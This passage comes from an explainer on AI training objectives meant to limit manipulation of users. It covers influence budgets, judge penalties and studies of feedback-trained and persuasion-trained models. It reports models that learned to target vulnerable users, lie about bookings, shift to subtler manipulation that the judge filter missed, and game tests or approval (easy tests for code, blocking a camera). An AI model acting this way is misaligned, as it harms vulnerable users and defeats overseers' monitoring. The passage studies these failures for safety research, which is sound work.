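A general penalty is also poorly suited to encouraging teaching. In the constructed example, suppose training subtracts λ points for each point by which the user's valuation shifts. The scores become 4 for neutral, 7 − 4λ for informing and 10 − 7λ for hooking. Hooking scores highest if λ is below 6/7, and the neutral message scores highest if λ is above it. Informing never scores highest, whatever the size of the penalty. The same is true whenever hooking has a larger effect than informing and both give up the same amount of immediate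 reward.

### Natural shifts, no shifts and unanimous shifts

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 comparison of objectives includes three others that limit influence without asking how it works. Natural-shift reward scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had at that time if the system had done nothing:

Natural-shift reward = Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(θ<sub>t</sub> = θ | inaction) × R<sub>θ</sub>(step t)

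Here R<sub>θ</sub> is the reward function of someone in cognitive state θ. The objective accounts for changes of mind she would have had anyway, so it avoids some of the lock-in that comes from scoring everything by her initial preferences. In the constructed example, it gives scores of 4, 3 and 3, the same as blocking all influence.

The objective can still favour harmful influence as a side effect of serving natural preferences. The would-be poet would keep his ambition if left alone, so the assistant still pushes him into a life he comes to dislike. The objective also favours recommending clickbait, because it leaves out the reader's later disillusionment.

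Constrained real-time reward avoids both results. The system maximises the person's reward as she experiences it, but may use only policies that leave the probabilities of all her future cognitive states the same as if it did nothing. This rules out influence by definition, including side effects. It also rules out ordinary conversation that teaches her anything, because cognitive states include beliefs. In most of the paper's examples, the best remaining policy is to do nothing.

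ParetoUD applies the unanimity rule that kept Diana's trainer silent, so it allows only influence that is acceptable under every reachable reward function. The designer then picks a Pareto-optimal policy from those that pass, meaning that any other passing policy that is better for one version of the person is worse for another.

However, the unanimous approval that ParetoUD requires doesn't guarantee that the means are acceptable. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. The assistant should do this under both natural-shift reward and ParetoUD, even though Charlie, once anxious, is unhappy that he isn't drinking three. Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether the result is acceptable,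 and they call the example a little implausible. A rule against exploiting fear might forbid this method and require the assistant to suggest a larger glass instead.

### Five untested constraints

*Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD as so cautious that in real settings it would often recommend inaction. It proposes maximising an estimate of a person's wellbeing, subject to limits on how the system may change her. It calls these limits meta-preferences, although the designer sets them and a particular user might not share them:

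- **Inner coherence:** the system must not create too much conflict among her short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences may differ from those under a baseline policy only by a limited amount at each step and in total.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences must not be expected to grow.
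- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should preserve her options.

All except empowerment have a formal constraint. For bounded influence, the total limit is:

Σ<sub>t</sub> d(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>], E<sub>π₀</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>]) ≤ B

Here *d* measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π and under the baseline policy π₀, and B is the budget. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an AI tutor, it could be a human tutor, and this baseline would allow the AI to teach much more than a baseline of no tutor would.

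A budget does better than a penalty in the constructed example. If the user's valuation may shift by at most 5 points, the system may inform her but not hook her, and informing her is the best option left. But this depends on the hook shifting her valuation more than informing her does. A milder hook that raised her valuation to 7 would stay within the budget and return 8, one more than informing her.

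The formula also compares average preferences, so a policy equally likely to push someone towards either political extreme could leave her expected position unchanged and use none of the budget.

Epistemic integrity is the closest of the five constraints to a rule about evidence, but the honest prosecutor would satisfy it. One measure *Constructive Alignment* suggests is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turns out to be true. By this measure, the prosecutor's investigation lowers the judge's expected error from 0.21 to 0.15, even though she begins to convict innocent people. The constraint requires only that her beliefs not get worse, so he doesn't have to run the test that would help her most.

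Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as any test that relies on a person's final judgement, since Bob may be completely satisfied with having become a conspiracy theorist. Other constraints might still rule out influence that this one allows. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would probably violate epistemic integrity, and giving him a compulsive habit that kept him from his family would violate inner coherence if he still valued time with them.

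Nobody can yet say how well the combination works, because *Constructive Alignment* reports no experiments, even in simulation. It also doesn't specify how to measure each quantity, how strict to make each limit or which baseline to use, so two designers could adopt all five constraints and train tutors that behave quite differently. One tutor might be free to change a student's ambitions, while the other might barely be able to interest her in algebra.

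## Scoring the means of influence during training

Removing forbidden paths from a reward requires a model of how each message would change the person reading it. A developer without one can score the message itself. During training, a judge model reads each message and flags any manipulation it finds. The developer can then subtract a penalty from the reward, reject the flagged message, or reward messages that follow a written rule about means of influence.

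### How often the judge has to be right

Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 10 for manipulating a user and 7 for giving honest advice, and loses 5 whenever a judge flags its response as manipulation. If the judge detects a share *d* of manipulation and never flags honest advice, manipulation receives 10 − 5*d* on average, which is less than 7 only if *d* is more than 60%. If the judge also wrongly flags honest advice 20% of the time, honest advice receives 6 on average, and manipulation receives less than that only if the judge detects more than 80% of it.

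More generally, if *f* is the share of honest advice that the judge wrongly flags and P is the penalty, honest advice earns more when:

d > f + 3/P

The 3 is the extra reward for manipulation. A larger penalty lowers the detection rate the judge needs, but never below the judge's false-flag rate. The table compares three responses to a flag.

| Response to a flag | Manipulation earns | Honest advice earns | Detection needed, no false flags | Detection needed, 20% false flags |
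|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Subtract 5 | 10 − 5d | 7 − 5f | over 60% | over 80% |
| Subtract 15 | 10 − 15d | 7 − 15f | over 20% | over 40% |
| Give no reward | 10(1 − d) | 7(1 − f) | over 30% | over 44% |

Very large penalties can discourage honest advice. Suppose the assistant can also give a bland reply that earns 4 and never triggers a flag. If the judge wrongly flags 20% of honest advice, any penalty above 15 makes the bland reply the best choice, and the user gets no advice. For honest advice to remain the best choice, the designer has to set the penalty below 15, which requires a judge that detects more than 40% of manipulation.

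The last row of the table treats rejection as a reward of zero. Developers can instead discard flagged conversations, so that the model learns nothing from them. Then no detection rate short of 100% makes honest advice the better choice, because undetected manipulation still earns 10, more than honest advice does. Discarding most of the examples slows the learning but doesn't reverse the incentive, though slower learning may be enough in a short training run.

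If the judge only answers yes or no, a reward of 5 for complying with a written rule has the same effect as a penalty of 5 for breaking it. The two schemes differ by 5 points for every output, so they rank outputs in the same order. The advantage of a written rule is that it can require good conduct as well as forbid bad conduct. It could reward stating the strongest counter-evidence, or asking before trying to change someone's habits. It could also be as detailed as the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models. But the judge still has to recognise compliance, and its mistakes matter just as much.

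These detection rates can be harder to reach during training than on fixed transcripts, because training changes what the judge has to read. The judge in the Google DeepMind study found nearly 94% of the manipulative cues in a fixed set of clear examples. Suppose that 90% of the assistant's manipulation is obvious and the judge catches 95% of it, while the remaining 10% is subtle and the judge catches 40%. The overall detection rate is 89.5%, well above the 60% threshold. Yet with a penalty of 5 and no false flags, obvious manipulation receives an average reward of 5.25, honest advice 7 and subtle manipulation 8. Training will therefore favour subtle manipulation, and the overall detection rate will fall towards 40%.

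So the judge has to exceed the threshold for every kind of manipulation the system might try, and nobody can list them all in advance. To find out whether fewer flags mean less manipulation, a developer needs either people to read a sample or a second judge that played no part in the training.

### Filters on a model that learns from user ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested several filters on a language model that was learning to please its users. AI companies were becoming interested in training on user ratings such as a thumbs-up, which cost nothing to collect. The researchers simulated the users with other language models, because gathering new ratings from real people after every round of training would have been expensive and, for some topics, ethically doubtful.

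The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers then trained it towards the replies that users approved of and away from those they disapproved of. There were four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different opening situations. Users discussed a personal problem as if with a therapist, tried to book something with a tool that failed, asked whether to try something harmful, or asked about politics.

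When every simulated user was willing to reward harmful replies, the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, such as encouraging self-destructive habits and lying about whether bookings had succeeded. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful when trained this way.

Realistically, not everyone would reward such replies, especially from a therapist. The researchers therefore reran the therapy conversations with a mixture of users, only some of whom would approve of harmful replies. These users were given backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them and behaved harmfully with them, while treating the vast majority of other users appropriately. The reward favours this behaviour because most users give good advice the best ratings, while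 a few give them to harmful encouragement.

Harm aimed at so few people is easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a checker who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has more than a one in three chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the harm, as the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on them as it had before training.

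The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to filter the training data, in four ways:

- it discarded any conversation in which it judged the model's behaviour harmful
- it did the same with a written set of principles to apply
- it scored harm from 1 to 5, and discarded anything above 2
- it kept the flagged conversations as examples of what to avoid

The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best. Trying to combine the advantages of the graded score and negative examples didn't work. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings but backfired, because the model learned a subtler form of manipulation that seemed harder to detect.

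The judge missed much of the problem behaviour in two of the four settings, which partly explains these results. In the therapy and political conversations, it removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from what was left. One would expect this from a filter that discards examples without penalising manipulation. Using flagged conversations as negative examples did penalise it, but that didn't solve the problem either.

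Williams and colleagues also tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those scores could have concluded that the safety training had worked.

They also let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes while planning to deceive her for her own good. Such reasoning may not show how the model reached its reply. A judge that read this reasoning to determine the model's aim would often find a kind intention behind a harmful reply.

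The models in this experiment are now old, and a current judge would presumably catch more than GPT-4o-mini did. But the model in training would also be more capable, and the experiment can't show which would improve more. The user ratings were also simulated, and no real person took part. The researchers say these ratings don't represent real ones in every setting, but think some minority of users would plausibly give similar ratings.

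Researchers still train assistants with simulated users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares training small assistants on rewards directly from a simulated user with training them on rewards from a separate judge. Assistants trained with a separate judge performed significantly better on a general benchmark when the judge was a larger model. The benchmark measured general ability, but training with a weak judge may also teach acceptable influence poorly.

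### What real users reward

*Who's in Charge?* provides some later evidence about real ratings. It analysed more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, looking for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. This is broader than manipulation because it includes cases in which a user asks the assistant to make a personal decision for her and the assistant does so.

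Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions, and this held for each of the three. Where the transcript contained signs that a distortion had actually taken place, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave better ratings than average. But ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, and these conversations often included expressions of regret.

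People can only mark down influence that they notice. If a chatbot convinces someone of a falsehood, she thinks she has learned something and rates it accordingly. A reward based on such ratings would therefore tend to penalise influence that people regret straight away and reinforce influence that they never discover.

The analysis doesn't directly confirm the 2024 experiment. Users rated whole conversations, so their ratings don't show how they would have rated a better reply at a particular point. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. And the analysis describes what users liked without testing what a model would learn from their ratings.

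Developers usually train on a preference model instead of raw ratings, and *Who's in Charge?* tested one of these too. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which the next reply might be disempowering, for example because the user was asking what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to produce such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, Opus 4.5 labelled every reply, and the researchers took the one the preference model scored highest. Picking the best of 32 replies imitates the effect of training on the preference model. Picking from a larger number selects more strongly for high scores.

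| Preference model | How it chooses | Effect on the rate of disempowering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained to be helpful, honest and harmless | Highest preference score | No substantial change in either direction |
| Artificial, always avoids | A reply labelled acceptable, if there is one | Lowest rate that selection could achieve |
| Artificial, always selects | A reply labelled disempowering, if there is one | Highest rate that selection could produce |

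The two artificial models are only reference points, which the researchers constructed from the labels. They show how much difference selection could have made. Suppose each reply to a prompt has a 90% chance of being disempowering. If the replies are independent, at least one of the 32 will not be disempowering about 97% of the time, so a preference model that penalized disempowering replies could usually have selected a better one.

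The standard model was less of a problem than raw ratings would suggest, because it didn't strongly favour disempowering replies. But it didn't discourage them either, so a model that already tended to give such replies would probably continue to. The prompts were deliberately difficult and don't represent ordinary use. The paper recommends preference models that explicitly account for empowerment, which amounts to adding a term for the means of influence.

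The labels give some idea of how hard that would be. The researchers found that Opus 4.5 sometimes labelled similar replies differently for no apparent reason. In other cases, two replies gave identical advice but received different labels only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". If a developer used these labels as a reward, the model could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice. The noise also means the true effect of selection may be smaller than the measured one.

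### Paying for every turn of persuasion

Rewarding each step in a conversation is different from setting a rule about means, though the two are easy to confuse because both apply to more than the final result. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) show the difference in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, where they train a small language model to persuade a simulated listener to agree to something. The listener is a larger model with a hidden personality and its own reasons to resist. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer wants a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol that he helped to develop.

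After each exchange, the training procedure copies the conversation and asks the listener three questions that the persuader never sees. Has the persuader understood what worries me? Is the persuader persuasive? Am I more open to the proposal than I was? For each question, the procedure subtracts the probability that the listener would answer "no" from the probability of "yes". The average of the three results is the listener's belief score, B, which runs from −1 to 1. The reward for turn *t* is half the change in this score:

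r<sub>t</sub> = (B<sub>t</sub> − B<sub>t−1</sub>) / 2

Over a conversation of T turns, these rewards sum to (B<sub>T</sub> − B<sub>0</sub>) / 2 because the intermediate scores cancel. If the listener's score goes from −0.8 to −0.2 and then to 0.6, the two turns earn 0.3 and 0.4, for a total of 0.7. Any other conversation that took the listener from −0.8 to 0.6 would also earn 0.7, whether the persuader used accurate figures or invented ones. The persuader can learn from the rewards which turns worked, but the method used in a turn changes the reward only through its effect on the listener.

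The persuader also receives a reward at the end, ranging from +3 for full agreement to −3 for rejection, plus a judge's score for strategy. The strategy score is based on whether the persuader asked about the listener's concerns, adapted to them, and changed its approach when it met resistance. None of these rewards depends on whether what the persuader said was true.

The combination made the system much more persuasive. It won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the turn-by-turn reward and 25.8% for the best untrained model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Turn-by-turn rewards alone reached only 19.2%, because they did little to encourage the persuader to ask for a decision. The trained system also persuaded listeners it had not encountered in training, winning full agreement in 45% of cases when Claude Haiku 4.5 played the listener and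 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

The model's learned behaviour doesn't look especially sinister. In about 80% of its opening messages, it asked the listener an open question about their concerns, and it later moved on to concrete plans and requests for a commitment. This may partly reflect the simulation, where pressure tends to fail because listeners are instructed to resist it and to end repetitive conversations. The reward would presumably favour pressure if the listener gave in to it.

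Liu and colleagues leave ethical constraints to future work and have not tested the system on people. They suggest adding a question about whether the listener feels pressured, with "yes" counting against the persuader, though none of their experiments used one. This would bring the reward closer to a restriction on means, but their formula rewards changes, so the persuader loses points when the pressure rises and regains them when it falls. If the listener feels pressured halfway through and comfortable by the end, the net penalty is zero. A restriction on pressure would have to penalize it when it occurred, without restoring the points later. It would also need another way to detect influence that the listener doesn't feel.

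### Approval that doesn't wait for results

A system could also learn from someone's opinion of each action before anyone knows how it turned out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method of this kind, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary training, an action gets credit for all the reward that follows it. MONA credits the action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

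Ordinary training: immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA: immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer can consider an action's long-term effects when deciding whether to approve it, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens afterward. MONA is meant to prevent what the paper calls multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes several actions that together earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. A system trained with MONA gains nothing from setting up a later reward unless the setup itself looks good to the overseer.

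This would make the choice of horizon easier, since a system that looks only one step ahead won't turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist but will still pick clickbait. With MONA, an overseer who foresees that a clickbait headline will disappoint the reader can give it a low approval score. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, showing him more conspiracy content earns an immediate reward, which only the overseer's disapproval could outweigh.

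None of the paper's three experiments measured whether a system manipulates people. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write very easy tests so that poor code would pass. With MONA, it earned less reward during training, but its code did better on held-out tests. In the second, a model assessed loan applications, and ordinary training, but not MONA, taught it to rely on a fact about the applicant that it was supposed to ignore. The third was a simple grid world in which ordinary training, with a long enough horizon, taught an agent to block a camera so that it could score twice.

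Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent bad behaviour that pays off in a single step, and give the example of a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. They add that it leaves an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for instance by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. In the 2024 experiment on user ratings, the therapy and political conversations consisted of a single reply, so MONA would have had no multi-step incentive to remove. It seems better suited to a companion chatbot that might spend weeks making someone dependent on it before asking for money.

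The rule against using outcomes is also easy to break by accident. In the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the later decisions of a separate, fixed model, and the forbidden behaviour came back because the system learned to influence that model. A company would probably reintroduce the incentive in much the same way if it based its approval scores on how long users stayed after similar messages.

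MONA may also reduce performance, since a system can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. The paper advises against using MONA on current systems and recommends better monitoring for now. The method is designed for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, which would include a persuader whose arguments nobody can follow.

In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers meant to penalise the model for mentioning the forbidden fact but accidentally reversed the sign and rewarded it instead. The results were much the same. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention the fact, so it rarely tried the behaviour that the reversed penalty would have encouraged. A developer who had only the intended run might have credited the penalty with good behaviour that was there from the start. To know whether a penalty on manipulation has any effect,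 a developer has to train a second model without it.

### Values learned before the reward

If a model's initial tendencies affect what it tries, a developer could shape those tendencies first. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) do this during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers usually wait until after this stage to train a model to act as an assistant with particular values.

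The researchers wrote a constitution for the assistant. Another language model then read documents from the training data and wrote short first-person comments on them, from the point of view of someone who holds the constitution's values. The comments went into about 10% of the documents but made up only 0.55% of the training text. Later, they trained the assistant model on conversations in which the assistant had the same character, to connect the values to its role.

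At the larger of the two sizes, 3 billion parameters, the model chose the option that followed the constitution 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for a model that had only the later training. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. The model also chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often. At the smaller size, the difference on the dilemmas was only about 2 points. Adding the comments only at the end of pretraining made the model harder to trick into harmful answers, but didn't improve its choices in the dilemmas.

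These tests measure honesty in part, but they don't directly test manipulation. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers fabricated results in a drug trial and can either report or hide them, but the model only has to prefer one of two written options. The paper's main evaluations use multiple-choice questions and attempts to obtain harmful answers, and neither puts the model in a conversation where it could gain by manipulating the user. A model might choose the honest option every time in these tests and still flatter a lonely user to keep them from leaving.

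We also don't know whether the values would survive training on a reward, which Minder and colleagues name as an open problem. They did train their finished models further on chemistry texts. This weakened the values in every model, though the models that had received the comments from the beginning still held them more strongly than the others. Mixing in 5% safety examples restored most of what the models had lost.

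In the experiment on user ratings, by contrast, safety examples barely helped, even when they made up 75% of the data. The models and methods were different, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But training on chemistry texts weakens a model's values only incidentally, while training on ratings from users who approve of harmful replies rewards the model for abandoning them. The informative test would be to train a model with these early values on the ratings of simulated users, 2% of them vulnerable, and see how it treats the vulnerable users.
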